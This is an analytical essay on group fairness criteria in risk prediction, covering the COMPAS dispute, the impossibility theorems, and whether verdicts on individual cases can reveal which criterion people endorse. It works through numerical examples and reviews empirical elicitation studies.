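# Can human judgments of individual outcomes reveal which group fairness criterion people endorse?

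## The criteria, why they conflict, and three ways of asking people

A group fairness criterion requires some rate to be equal across groups over a whole set of decisions. The rate might be the share of applicants a bank approves, or the share of harmless defendants a risk tool marks as dangerous. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) note in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* that the standard criteria all require group averages to match.

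Several attractive fairness criteria cannot all be met at once when groups have different base rates, meaning that the predicted outcome occurs for a larger share of one group than another. Mathematics can't settle which criterion to choose, so researchers have asked ordinary people. Some describe group rates and ask which system people prefer. Others ask whether individual defendants or borrowers were treated fairly, then infer which criterion fits the answers. The second method is appealing because almost anyone can say whether a judge treated one person fairly. But it can reveal which criterion people endorse only if their judgments of individuals contain that information, which is partly a question of logic and partly one of experiment.

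### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. It counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the tool wrongly flagged 44.9% of black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28.0% of black and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

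Northpointe, the developer, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias, according to *Response to ProPublica*, a statement on the website of equivant, which sells the product. Its defence used the same data. Among defendants above the cut-off, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a flag indicated roughly the same chance of reoffending in either group. Other critics looked at the scores themselves, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that defendants with a given score reoffended at about the same rate in both groups.

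The two sides were mostly measuring different things, but ProPublica's data also contain an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces it to the way the newsroom built the dataset, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% after correction. The error distorts the share of flagged people who reoffend but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains after the correction.

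### One table, several criteria

All of these measures come from cross-tabulating predictions against outcomes. For example, a rule might flag anyone with three or more prior offences in two groups of 100 people each. In both groups, 60% of those flagged reoffend, as do 20% of the others. The only difference is that 60 people in group A have three or more prior offences, compared with 30 in group B.

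| | Flagged, reoffends (true positive) | Flagged, does not (false positive) | Not flagged, reoffends (false negative) | Not flagged, does not (true negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 36 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Group B | 18 | 12 | 14 | 56 |

The base rates are 44% in group A and 32% in group B. Each criterion requires a ratio between certain cells to be the same in both groups.

| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | Group A | Group B |
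|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Flagged people, as a share of everyone | 60% | 30% |
| Equal false positive rates | Flagged people, as a share of those who do not reoffend | 42.9% | 17.6% |
| Equal false negative rates | Unflagged people, as a share of those who reoffend | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Predictive parity | Reoffenders, as a share of flagged people | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy parity | Correct predictions, as a share of everyone | 68% | 74% |

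Equalized odds requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be equal across groups. The rule fails this criterion badly, although it does not use group membership and treats any two people with the same record alike. Of the five criteria in the table, the rule satisfies only predictive parity.

Calibration applies to scores rather than flags. A score is calibrated if, in each group, the outcome occurs at the predicted rate among people who receive that score. If the rule had assigned a risk of 60% to people with long records and 20% to everyone else, it would have been calibrated for both A and B. Chouldechova uses a weaker version, which requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, whatever that rate is. It suits COMPAS because a score of 7 out of 10 is not a probability.

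A calibrated score can fail predictive parity, although the two criteria look similar. Suppose a tool flags 40 people in each group, all with scores of either 50% or 80%. If one group has ten people at 80% and thirty at 50%, 23 of its flagged members reoffend. If the other has thirty at 80% and ten at 50%, 29 of its flagged members do. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but flagged people reoffend at a higher rate in the second.

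Even specialists conflate these notions. Chouldechova describes Northpointe's reply as a defence of predictive parity. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) describes it as a defence of calibration, and *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a defence of equal accuracy.

Each side of the COMPAS dispute had a reason to care about its own measure. Chouldechova showed that when a flag brings a harsher penalty, the gap between groups in the average penalty of people who do not reoffend equals the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a flag adds a year to a sentence, the members of group A who do not reoffend serve on average three months more than those of group B. In support of calibration, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent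 Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a score means different things in different groups, a judge has a clear incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

Few people defended demographic parity in this dispute. Chouldechova thought it suited hiring and admissions but was hard to justify for predictions of reoffending, and she left it out of her analysis.

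### Why the criteria conflict

Write p for a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the rule correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. The other (1 − p)N do not reoffend, and the rule wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR of those. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is by definition (1 − PPV)/PPV. Hence

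(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and rearranging gives the identity on which Chouldechova's argument rests:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The right-hand side is 44/56 × 40/60 × 36/44 = 42.9% for group A and 32/68 × 40/60 × 18/32 = 17.6% for group B, both of which match the table.

Suppose that two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR. The last two factors are then identical, so the false positive rates can differ only through p/(1 − p), the odds of reoffending. When base rates differ, these odds differ, so the false positive rates must too. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A tool with the same PPV and FNR for both groups would therefore have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

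Chouldechova proved that a rule satisfying predictive parity cannot also have equal false positive and equal false negative rates when the base rates differ. Any two of the three quantities can be equal across groups if the third differs. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that the result does not apply to a rule that makes no correct flags, or to one that makes no false flags. For example, a rule that flags half of the reoffenders in each group and nobody else has a false positive rate of zero, a false negative rate of 50% and a PPV of 100% in both groups, whatever the base rates. Perfect prediction is a special case of a rule that makes no false flags.

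Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion theorem for scores. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within each group;
- the same average score in both groups among people for whom the outcome does not occur;
- the same average score in both groups among people for whom it does.

The last two extend equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates from yes-or-no flags to scores. By the theorem, all three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

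The proof uses the fact that, under calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. If p is the share of the group that reoffends, x the average score of people who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do, then (1 − p)x + py = p. This gives x = 0.79(1 − y) for group A and x = 0.47(1 − y) for group B. The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, which is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning a score of 100% for every reoffender and 0% for everyone else. The calibrated scores in the example are 60% and 20%, so the averages differ between the groups. People who do not reoffend have an average score of 37% in A and 27% in B, and reoffenders average 53% in A and 43% in B.

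When base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three conditions, but it will not necessarily do so. The simplest score that does gives everyone the same number, which is of little use to a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies whether a human judge or a computer estimates the risk.

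Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria as well. Matsui Smola and Smola set out all three pairings for groups with unequal base rates:

- Demographic parity and calibration can never hold together. A calibrated score averages 44% in group A and 32% in group B, whereas demographic parity for scores would require the same distribution, and so the same average, in both.
- Demographic parity and equal error rates hold together only if the predictions are useless. With common error rates, the gap between the groups' flagging rates equals the gap in base rates times (1 − FNR − FPR). That product is zero only when the rule flags reoffenders and everybody else equally often, as a coin toss would.
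- Equal error rates and calibration hold together only for a perfect score. The proof takes equal error rates to mean equality at every possible cut-off.

Predictive parity cannot replace calibration in the first pairing, because it can hold together with demographic parity. If the rule flagged a random half of the 60 people with long records in group A, it would flag 30 people in each group, and on average 18 of each 30 would reoffend, so both criteria would hold. But the reoffending rate among unflagged people would then differ, at 37% in A and 20% in B.

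These theorems do not cover accuracy parity. Groups with different base rates can have both equal accuracy and equal false positive rates if their false negative rates are allowed to differ. Harrison and colleagues write that these two criteria cannot be achieved together and cite both impossibility results, but neither result implies this.

Matsui Smola and Smola then ask whether the trouble lies in these particular combinations or in any checklist. They treat a criterion as a function of a person's features whose average must be the same in both groups. For demographic parity, the function equals 1 if the rule flags the person and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two groups' feature distributions can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and the criterion holds when that distance is zero. A finite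 checklist covers only finitely many directions, so the arrow can extend zero distance in all of them and still have length. They call the result the Pokémon theorem: if the groups' features are distributed differently and every criterion on a finite checklist holds, some other criterion fails. The criterion that measures the arrow along its own direction always fails. Unlike the older theorems, this one applies even when the base rates are equal.

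The authors conclude that no finite checklist certifies fairness. Their proof is somewhat narrower because it defines "fairness" as the two groups having identical distributions of features, and they grant that whether a leftover difference matters depends on the application. A finite list can also suffice when the features take only finitely many values. In the two-group example, the only recorded feature is whether a person has three or more priors, so equal flagging rates would show that the groups match. The theorem limits what a satisfied criterion proves about a system, but it doesn't address which criterion people would choose.

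### Three ways of asking

A person's judgments can relate to a criterion in three ways. They can satisfy it, be predicted by it, or reflect the person's endorsement of it. Suppose a woman goes through the 200 people in the example one by one and flags exactly those with three or more priors. Her decisions satisfy predictive parity, even if she never noticed anyone's group. The criterion predicts her judgments if it also forecasts what she will decide about people she has not yet seen. She endorses it only if she accepts that a system ought to have equal predictive values across groups. Studies differ in which of these relations they observe, in large part because they ask people different questions.

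A case judgment is a verdict on how one person, or one pair of people, was or should be treated. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asks for such a judgment on whether a risk system should treat two particular defendants "similarly". Saxena and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, had participants rate ways a loan officer might divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. They said they were testing perceptions of the outcomes that various definitions allow, "not the definitions themselves". *A Human-in-the-loop Framework* (Yaghini, Krause and Heidari, 2019) draws a stronger inference. It describes an experiment that presents two hypothetical defendants at a time and uses each participant's answers to estimate the mathematical formula that best captures that person's idea of fairness.

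Some data that resemble case judgments are actually forecasts. As *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) recounts, Dressel and Farid recruited about 400 online workers in a 2018 study, gave them short descriptions of COMPAS defendants and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders* (2023) reuses those answers. It counts every mismatch between a worker and COMPAS as disagreement with the tool, although the workers were not asked what was fair, and then assesses the tool against several group criteria.

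In a set comparison, people judge a displayed set of individual outcomes, and the researcher infers a criterion from their judgment. The model for this design is Srivastava, Heidari and Krause's *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019). Its participants saw ten hypothetical people, with colours marking race and gender, along with each person's true outcome and the predictions of two algorithms. Each participant answered the question "Which of the two algorithms is more discriminatory?" at most 20 times. A computer chose each new pair of algorithms based on the earlier answers, to distinguish quickly between four candidate criteria: demographic parity, accuracy parity, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, so making it equal amounts to predictive parity. Participants could work out the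 group rates from the display, but the question did not mention them.

Direct elicitation asks people to state properties of a whole system or choose between them. Harrison and colleagues described a city that was considering using a model to decide who gets bail. They showed each participant two models, with each model's results for white and African-American defendants, and asked which was more fair. In one version, the first model was right 61% of the time for both groups but mistakenly denied bail at a rate of 45% for one group and 24% for the other. The second mistakenly denied bail at a rate of 35% for both groups but was right 79% of the time for one and 53% for the other. The researchers replaced the term "false positive" with "mistakenly denied bail", which meant that a defendant would have come to their trial although the model predicted otherwise. They left out equalized odds because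 they found it too hard to explain briefly.

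## What verdicts on single cases can determine in principle

A group fairness criterion applies to a set of decisions, so no single decision can satisfy or violate one. Flagging one defendant with four prior offences doesn't make false positive rates equal or unequal. A verdict on that decision can be evidence of whether someone endorses a criterion only if she takes other defendants into account. If she considers only the defendant and the decision, her verdict stays the same when the mix of people changes, even though the group rates change.

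### The same verdicts in two populations

Suppose a woman reviews the rule that flags anyone with three or more prior offences. She thinks a record that long justifies a flag and a shorter one does not, so she approves every decision. If each group has 100 people, 50 of them with long records, the rule flags 50 people in each group. Of these, 30 reoffend, as do 10 of the 50 who are not flagged. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 33%, a false negative rate of 25%, a predictive value of 60% and an accuracy of 70%, so all the criteria hold. If group A instead has 60 long records and group B has 30, and people with long and short records reoffend at the same rates as before, only predictive parity holds. She still approves every decision for the same reasons, without ever having considered a group rate.

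Suppose a researcher assumes that she accepts every fairness criterion that her approved decisions satisfy. The researcher would conclude that she accepts all the criteria in one population but only predictive parity in the other. Her opinions are the same in both, so at least one conclusion must be wrong.

People with different convictions can also give the same verdicts. A man who believes strongly in demographic parity might approve each of these decisions too, if the researcher shows him one defendant at a time and never mentions how many others the rule flags. Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise. The probability that a person endorses criterion k, given their answers, is proportional to

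P(k) × P(answers | k).

If people's verdicts depend only on the defendant and the decision, they are equally likely whichever criterion people endorse, so observing them doesn't change the probability of any criterion. A researcher who starts by giving each of four criteria a 25% probability will still give each 25% after a thousand verdicts.

Case verdicts might happen to correlate with people's views about group fairness. For example, supporters of demographic parity might be more lenient towards defendants in general. But a researcher could discover that correlation only by asking some people directly which criterion they support.

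Judgments about pairs have the same limit. If someone thinks a man with four priors and a man with five deserve similar treatment, that opinion doesn't depend on how many such men each group contains.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) describes a case with the same structure. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reports the label as a risk score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Room A has twelve people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins, while room B has ten with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. Half of the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. Of the eleven criteria Hedden lists, only calibration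 is satisfied.

If some people swap rooms so that each room has six 75% coins, four 12.5% coins, five 60% coins and five 40% coins, all eleven criteria hold, although nobody's coin or prediction has changed. Hedden uses the original arrangement to argue that most of these criteria are not necessary for fairness, since the algorithm treats nobody worse because of their room. The example also illustrates the problem with inferring a criterion from verdicts on single cases, since anyone who approves each prediction will approve it under both arrangements.

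### What single cases reveal about the cost of errors

Verdicts on individuals do contain information about how bad a person thinks each kind of mistake is. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging someone who would not reoffend, c_FN the cost of failing to flag someone who would, and r the defendant's risk. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − r) × c_FP, and not flagging has an expected cost of r × c_FN. Flagging is therefore at least as good when

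r ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derive a more general version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions. In their example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50%.

The woman in the example approves of flagging people at a 60% risk and of leaving them alone at 20%. Her verdicts fit any threshold between those figures, so she might think a wrong flag is anywhere from just over a quarter as bad as a missed reoffender to one and a half times as bad. Even this range assumes that she is weighing risks. She may simply think that anyone who commits a third offence forfeits any claim to leniency.

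Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out when observed decisions can narrow such a range. They study inverse decision theory, which tries to recover the costs a person assigns to errors from the decisions that person makes. For someone who minimises expected cost, this amounts to finding the risk at which decisions switch from no to yes. To locate the threshold to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, a researcher needs about

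log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how densely cases cluster around the threshold. If risks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, 74 decisions would locate the threshold to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

When no cases lie near the threshold, p is zero and more data of the same kind do not help. In the two-group example, nobody's risk lies between 20% and 60%, so ten thousand more defendants like these would not narrow the range of possible thresholds. One verdict on a defendant with a 40% risk would halve it. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that decisions made when the facts are certain cannot reveal how harmful a person thinks one kind of error is relative to the other. For example, nobody would convict a defendant they knew to be innocent, however they weighed false convictions against false acquittals.

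A researcher can use the same method to test whether a person holds two groups to one standard, by estimating the threshold for each group separately and comparing them. Laidlaw and Russell prove that equal thresholds imply calibration, in the weaker sense that Chouldechova uses, for some risk score behind the decisions. If the thresholds differ and some people's risks fall between them, the decisions violate this condition. In the two-group example, nobody's risk falls between 30% and 50%, so a reviewer who applied a threshold of 30% to group A and 50% to group B would give the same verdicts as one who treated the groups alike.

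Anyone who judges each defendant by an accurate estimate of risk, with one cut-off for all, automatically satisfies calibration, so even a well-estimated common threshold would not show that a person endorses it. The same person will usually produce unequal error rates, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, because error rates depend on how risk is distributed on both sides of the cut-off. They call this the problem of infra-marginality. A higher false positive rate in one group is therefore not evidence that the person thinks false positives matter less in that group.

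### When an answer carries information

A supporter of equal false positive rates who acted on that view would have to decide differently. In the population with 60 and 30 long records, she could equalise the two rates by flagging only about 25 of the 60 people with long records in group A, chosen at random. In the population with 50 long records in each group, she could flag everyone with a long record. So how she treats the same man in group A with three priors depends on how many other people have similar records.

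Verdicts on single cases can reveal something about a criterion if they respond to other people's outcomes. For this, participants must see the decisions about other people and, for every criterion except demographic parity, what actually happened to those people afterward. A judge deciding about bail doesn't yet know what will happen, but a researcher can supply this information for past or hypothetical defendants, as Srivastava and colleagues did.

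The criteria must also disagree about the options on offer. If both groups have 50 long records, approval of the three-priors rule is compatible with every criterion, so it doesn't show which one a person endorses. The impossibility theorems of Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova show that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no system can satisfy certain criteria together. A person who wants one of them then has to give up another, which makes a choice between systems informative. Unequal base rates aren't necessary, since Hedden's rooms separate the criteria without them, but they rule out a system that satisfies every criterion.

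One such choice could be between the three-priors rule and an adjusted rule in the population with 60 and 30 long records. The adjusted rule flags a random 48 of the 60 people with long records in group A. In group B, it flags all 30 people with long records and a random 14 of the other 70. The average results for groups A and B are as follows.

| | Three-priors rule (A, B) | Adjusted rule (A, B) |
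|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 60%, 30% | 48%, 44% |
| False positive rate | 43%, 18% | 34%, 34% |
| False negative rate | 18%, 44% | 35%, 35% |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 60%, 60% | 60%, 47% |
| Accuracy | 68%, 74% | 66%, 66% |

Someone who cares only about predictive parity should choose the three-priors rule, and someone who cares only about equalized odds should choose the adjusted one. But one choice can't identify either criterion, because people could choose either rule for other reasons. The adjusted rule also gives the groups equal accuracy and nearly equal shares of flags, so it would appeal to supporters of accuracy parity and demographic parity. Someone might prefer the three-priors rule without caring about predictive parity, either because it makes more correct predictions overall (142 out of 200, compared with 131) or because it involves no lottery. Srivastava and colleagues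 removed the confound of overall accuracy by showing only pairs of algorithms that were equally accurate overall.

The researcher also needs a list of candidate criteria, and any conclusion is relative to that list. Srivastava and colleagues gave four criteria equal probability before the first question, and the probabilities of those four always added up to 100%, whatever a participant answered. If a participant objected that an algorithm treated two similar people differently, the procedure could only assign her to whichever of the four best fit her answers.

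Finally, the researcher needs a model of how someone who holds a criterion would answer. With ten people on the screen, both algorithms will often violate a given criterion to some degree, so the model has to include a measure of how large each violation is. Srivastava and colleagues used an index of inequality between groups. The model also has to allow for people mistakenly giving answers that don't match their convictions. If the measure of violation or the allowance for mistakes is wrong, the procedure can favour the wrong criterion even when the right one is on the list.

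### Inheriting a property from a reviewer

Some researchers have tried to connect case judgments to group criteria without asking about groups. Telukunta and Nadendla (2022) propose a latent assessment model in *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback*. It assumes that an auditor has a private rule f, which assigns to each person x the output that the auditor thinks is right. The auditor calls the system's output g(x) unfair if its distance from f(x) is at least some tolerance ε. For instance, an auditor who thinks a defendant with a felony charge and several prior offences should get a high risk score will object to a low one. The system fits the model if the distance is less than ε for every possible person, so that the auditor never objects.

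Telukunta and Nadendla then prove that such a system approximately inherits the group properties of the auditor's rule. If the shares of each group that f classifies as positive differ by less than δ, the shares under g differ by less than 2Mε + δ. The proof splits the gap between groups under g into three parts:

- the difference between g and f in one group, which is less than Mε;
- the difference between the groups under f, which is less than δ;
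- the difference between f and g in the other group, which is again less than Mε.

If M = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, the gap under g is less than 12 percentage points. They state matching results for equal false negative rates (which they call "equal opportunity") and predictive parity ("calibration").

M comes from the continuity assumption that a small change in the rule's outputs can change a group's rates only by a proportionally small amount. This assumption can fail when a system turns scores into flags. Suppose the auditor would give everyone in group A a score of 0.51, the system gives them 0.49, and the cut-off is 0.5. The scores differ by only 0.02, but the share flagged falls from 100% to zero. M would have to be at least 50 to cover this case, which would make the guarantee worthless. If the outputs are simply yes or no, with a distance of 1 between them, any tolerance up to 1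 requires the system to agree with the auditor about everyone, so its rates are trivially the same.

The authors omit the proofs of the results on false negative rates and predictive parity because, they say, these resemble the proof for demographic parity. The resemblance is weaker for predictive parity, because its rate is calculated only over the people the system flags, and that set changes when g replaces f. In a group with very few flags, changing one decision can change the rate substantially.

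Even with the assumption in place, these results show only what an auditor's rule does and don't reveal what the auditor believes groups are owed. The woman who approves the three-priors rule would give a similar system demographic parity in the population with 50 long records per group, but a gap of 30 percentage points in the one with 60 and 30. She holds the same rule in both cases, so neither the parity nor the gap can be her view of what a system should achieve.

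Telukunta and Nadendla blur this distinction when they illustrate their model with a rule they invented for the COMPAS data. The rule flags defendants who have one to three prior offences and a felony charge, or more than three and a misdemeanour charge. Read literally, it doesn't flag someone with more than three priors and a felony charge. The rule came closer to equality between groups in the share receiving each prediction than on the other measures, and they concluded that "the auditor prefers statistical parity over calibration". The "auditor" was the rule itself, a formula they describe as arbitrary. They also applied the model to predictions made by real people, which raises the same question of what satisfying a criterion shows about a person.

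Endorsing a fairness criterion can mean several things. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that people interpreted questions about demographic parity and equalized odds in different ways. Some thought the question was whether meeting the criterion was enough to make a tool for predicting child maltreatment fair. Others thought it was whether someone should force the tool to meet the criterion, and they doubted that forced equality would be fair. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher defends another view, that unequal rates are evidence of unfairness that other facts can outweigh. Someone who holds this view may be alarmed by a gap in false positive rates without thinking that every fair system must have equal rates.

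### Fairness owed to individuals

Telukunta and Nadendla developed their model from a distinction in the philosophy of justice. The first version, *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* (2020), called a system "noncomparatively fair" if its output for each person was close to the auditor's assessment. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) extended the results on group fairness beyond demographic parity. Both versions warn that an auditor who discriminates does not supply a fair standard.

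The philosopher Joel Feinberg examined the distinction between comparative and noncomparative justice in a 1974 article, *Noncomparative Justice*. Justice is comparative when what one person is due depends on what others can claim, and noncomparative when it depends only on facts about that person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Justice*, the size of the slice of pie John should get normally depends on how many other people have a claim to the pie. But if someone has already promised John the whole pie, that promise alone settles what he is due. The two kinds of justice can conflict. Suppose several candidates deserve an honour equally, but there are too few honours for all of them. Honouring only some is unjust to the rest by comparison, but honouring nobody gives each candidate less than they deserve.

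This distinction supports the best defense of case judgments. People may think that fairness is owed to individuals, and that a defendant has grounds for complaint only if the decision about him was wrong given his own record and risk. If so, they have no preferred group criterion for a researcher to find. Case judgments would then be the right evidence of what they think is fair, and asking about group rates would push them to choose among standards they don't hold.

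Several authors take positions close to this. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) treats fairness as something "one can identify but not necessarily describe", and proposes learning it from a fair-minded person's judgments about which people are similar. Hedden doubts that fairness is owed to groups, and asks instead whether a system is unfair to individuals because of the group they belong to. Corbett-Davies and Goel often prefer to treat people of similar risk similarly, whatever error rates result.

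Calibration is the hardest criterion for an individualist to set aside. Hedden defends it because, without it, the same score is evidence of different risks for people in different groups. Fleisher replies with the case of a city that must decide which houses to clear of lead paint. Missing a house could poison children and the work is cheap, so the city gives every house the maximum score. Black homeowners' houses are more likely to contain lead, so the same score corresponds to different risks. Calibration therefore fails, yet nobody has reason to complain. If Fleisher is right, a person can care about treating each household properly and still reject even calibration as a requirement.

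Real risk tools judge each person partly by how other people behaved, which is a difficulty for the individualist. In Hedden's example, each coin's label states that coin's own chance, so Viganò and colleagues, whose objection Fleisher reports, argue that the example doesn't count against criteria such as equal false positive rates. Fleisher answers with a version in which the coins come from factory runs and someone labels each coin according to how earlier coins from its run landed. The predictions now depend on how other coins landed, and he still sees no unfairness.

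Individualism is also more plausible for some decisions than for others. A court can release every low-risk defendant, so releasing one need not prevent it from releasing another. A lender with limited capital can't fund every qualified applicant, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that lending decisions may have to depend on who else applies. Thomas Hurka, in *desert holistic and individualistic* (2014), argues that desert has comparative aspects as well as individual ones, so appealing to desert doesn't make justice noncomparative. A person might object when one of two equally guilty people escapes punishment, even if the other gets exactly what he deserves. But that objection compares two individuals, and a person can hold it without wanting any rate to be equal across groups.

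Case verdicts alone can't establish that someone is an individualist, because a supporter of demographic parity who sees one defendant at a time may approve the same decisions. A researcher would have to show the person the group totals and ask for the verdicts again. If the woman learned how much more often the three-priors rule flags harmless people in group A than in group B, and then objected to flags she had approved, other people's outcomes would evidently matter to her. If she still approved them, she might be an individualist or a supporter of predictive parity, which the rule satisfies. To distinguish these two possibilities, the researcher would need another population in which the decisions she approves violate predictive parity too.

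## Studies in which people judge or decide about individuals

### Forecasts treated as fairness judgments

Telukunta and Nadendla tested their latent assessment model on the predictions of reoffending that Dressel and Farid collected from 400 online workers. Each worker assessed 50 COMPAS defendants from descriptions covering gender, age, race and criminal history. The model requires an auditor's view of what output each person should receive, and Telukunta and Nadendla used the workers' predictions as that view.

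The researchers began with the raw answers. For each worker, they calculated the gap between groups on several criteria and counted a criterion as satisfied if the gap was within a tolerance, which they raised from zero to ten percentage points. More workers satisfied demographic parity than predictive parity or equal false negative rates. The paper calls this a "clear preference among fairness notions". At a tolerance of zero, only a few workers satisfied any criterion.

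The researchers then trained statistical models to imitate each worker. The best was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a defendant's features into a yes-or-no prediction. For 249 workers, it reproduced more than 80% of the answers. Sorting the workers by the criterion their fitted models satisfied gave different results.

| Criterion satisfied | Between men and women | Between racial groups |
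|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 5.75% | 0% |
| Equalized odds | 2.25% | 0% |
| Predictive parity | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| None of these | 64.5% | 90.5% |

Predictive parity now came first among the criteria, but most workers matched none. The paper presents these percentages as shares of the 249 workers, but they give whole numbers of people only if the total is 400. For example, 64.5% of 400 is 258, which is more than 249. The last row may therefore include the 151 workers whom the model imitated less well.

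One dataset can lead to two answers because a model can match most of a person's predictions and still have very different group rates. Suppose a worker sees 30 men and 20 women and predicts that half of each group will reoffend. Nine of the 15 men she flags reoffend (60%), as do four of the ten women (40%). Her predictions satisfy demographic parity but not predictive parity. Now suppose a model makes the same predictions, except that it doesn't flag five of those ten women, one of whom reoffends. It flags 50% of the men and 25% of the women, and 60% of the flagged people in each group reoffend. The model matches 90% of her predictions, but it satisfies predictive parity and fails demographic parity.

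Exact equality is unlikely with only 50 cases, whatever a worker believes. If a set contains 27 men and 23 women, a worker can flag exactly the same share of each only by flagging everybody or nobody. Even with 25 in each group, a worker who flagged people by tossing a fair coin would flag equal numbers only 11% of the time. The two shares would be within ten percentage points of each other 52% of the time, so the share of workers counted as satisfying a criterion depends heavily on the tolerance. Demographic parity is also easier to meet closely, because it is calculated from all 50 defendants, while predictive parity is calculated only from the flagged ones. For the worker tossing a coin, the typical gap (one standard deviation) between the shares flagged is about 14 points. If she flags 12 people in each group, and each has a 60% chance of reoffending, the typical gap in predictive value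 is about 20 points.

Nobody asked the workers what was fair, so better statistics could not show which fairness criterion they prefer. A worker who expects more men than women to reoffend may still want a court to detain equal shares of each, and one who expects equal shares to reoffend may have no opinion on what a court should do. The analysis shows only which criteria the workers' forecasts satisfied, and even that depends on whether the analyst uses the forecasts themselves or an imitation of them.

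### Dividing a loan

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* asked participants to rate the fairness of three ways a loan officer could divide $50,000 between two applicants who had each requested the full amount. Participants rated each on a slider from 1 ("not fair at all") to 9 ("completely fair"). The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the two repayment rates.

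The researchers matched these divisions to three definitions of fairness. The first requires treating similar people similarly. The second, a meritocratic rule, forbids favouring a worse applicant over a better one. The third, "calibrated fairness", requires rewarding people in proportion to merit, so applicants with repayment rates r₁ and r₂ receive shares of r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

In the first study, 200 American online workers each saw one of four pairs of applicants, with no information about race or gender.

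| Repayment rates | Proportional division | Proportional fairer than equal? | Proportional fairer than all to one? | Equal split or all to one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | No clear difference | Yes | Equal split fairer |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | Yes | Yes | No clear difference |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | Yes | No clear difference | All to one fairer |
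| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | Yes | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The proportional division did best overall. People seemed to respond to the ratio between the repayment rates as well as the difference. The rates differ by 80 percentage points in both of the last two pairs, but the better applicant is nine times as likely to repay in one and five times as likely in the other. That may explain why participants rated giving everything to one person above an equal split in the first of these pairs but not the second.

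Despite its name, "calibrated fairness" does not mean calibration within groups, as the paper notes. Calibration within groups requires risk estimates to be accurate in each group, whereas the proportional rule concerns how to divide money between two people, who need not belong to any group. An officer could follow the proportional rule using badly biased estimates, or have perfectly calibrated estimates and still give all the money to one applicant. The scenario gives the repayment rates as facts, so all three divisions are equally compatible with calibration.

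The ratings are hard to interpret even as a test of the three definitions. The meritocratic rule permits all three divisions, since none gives the worse applicant more than the better one. Saxena and colleagues reasoned that people who preferred this rule would rate the divisions about equally. But someone can believe that a lender must never favour the worse applicant and still like one of the permitted divisions best, so high ratings for the proportional division don't rule out that belief.

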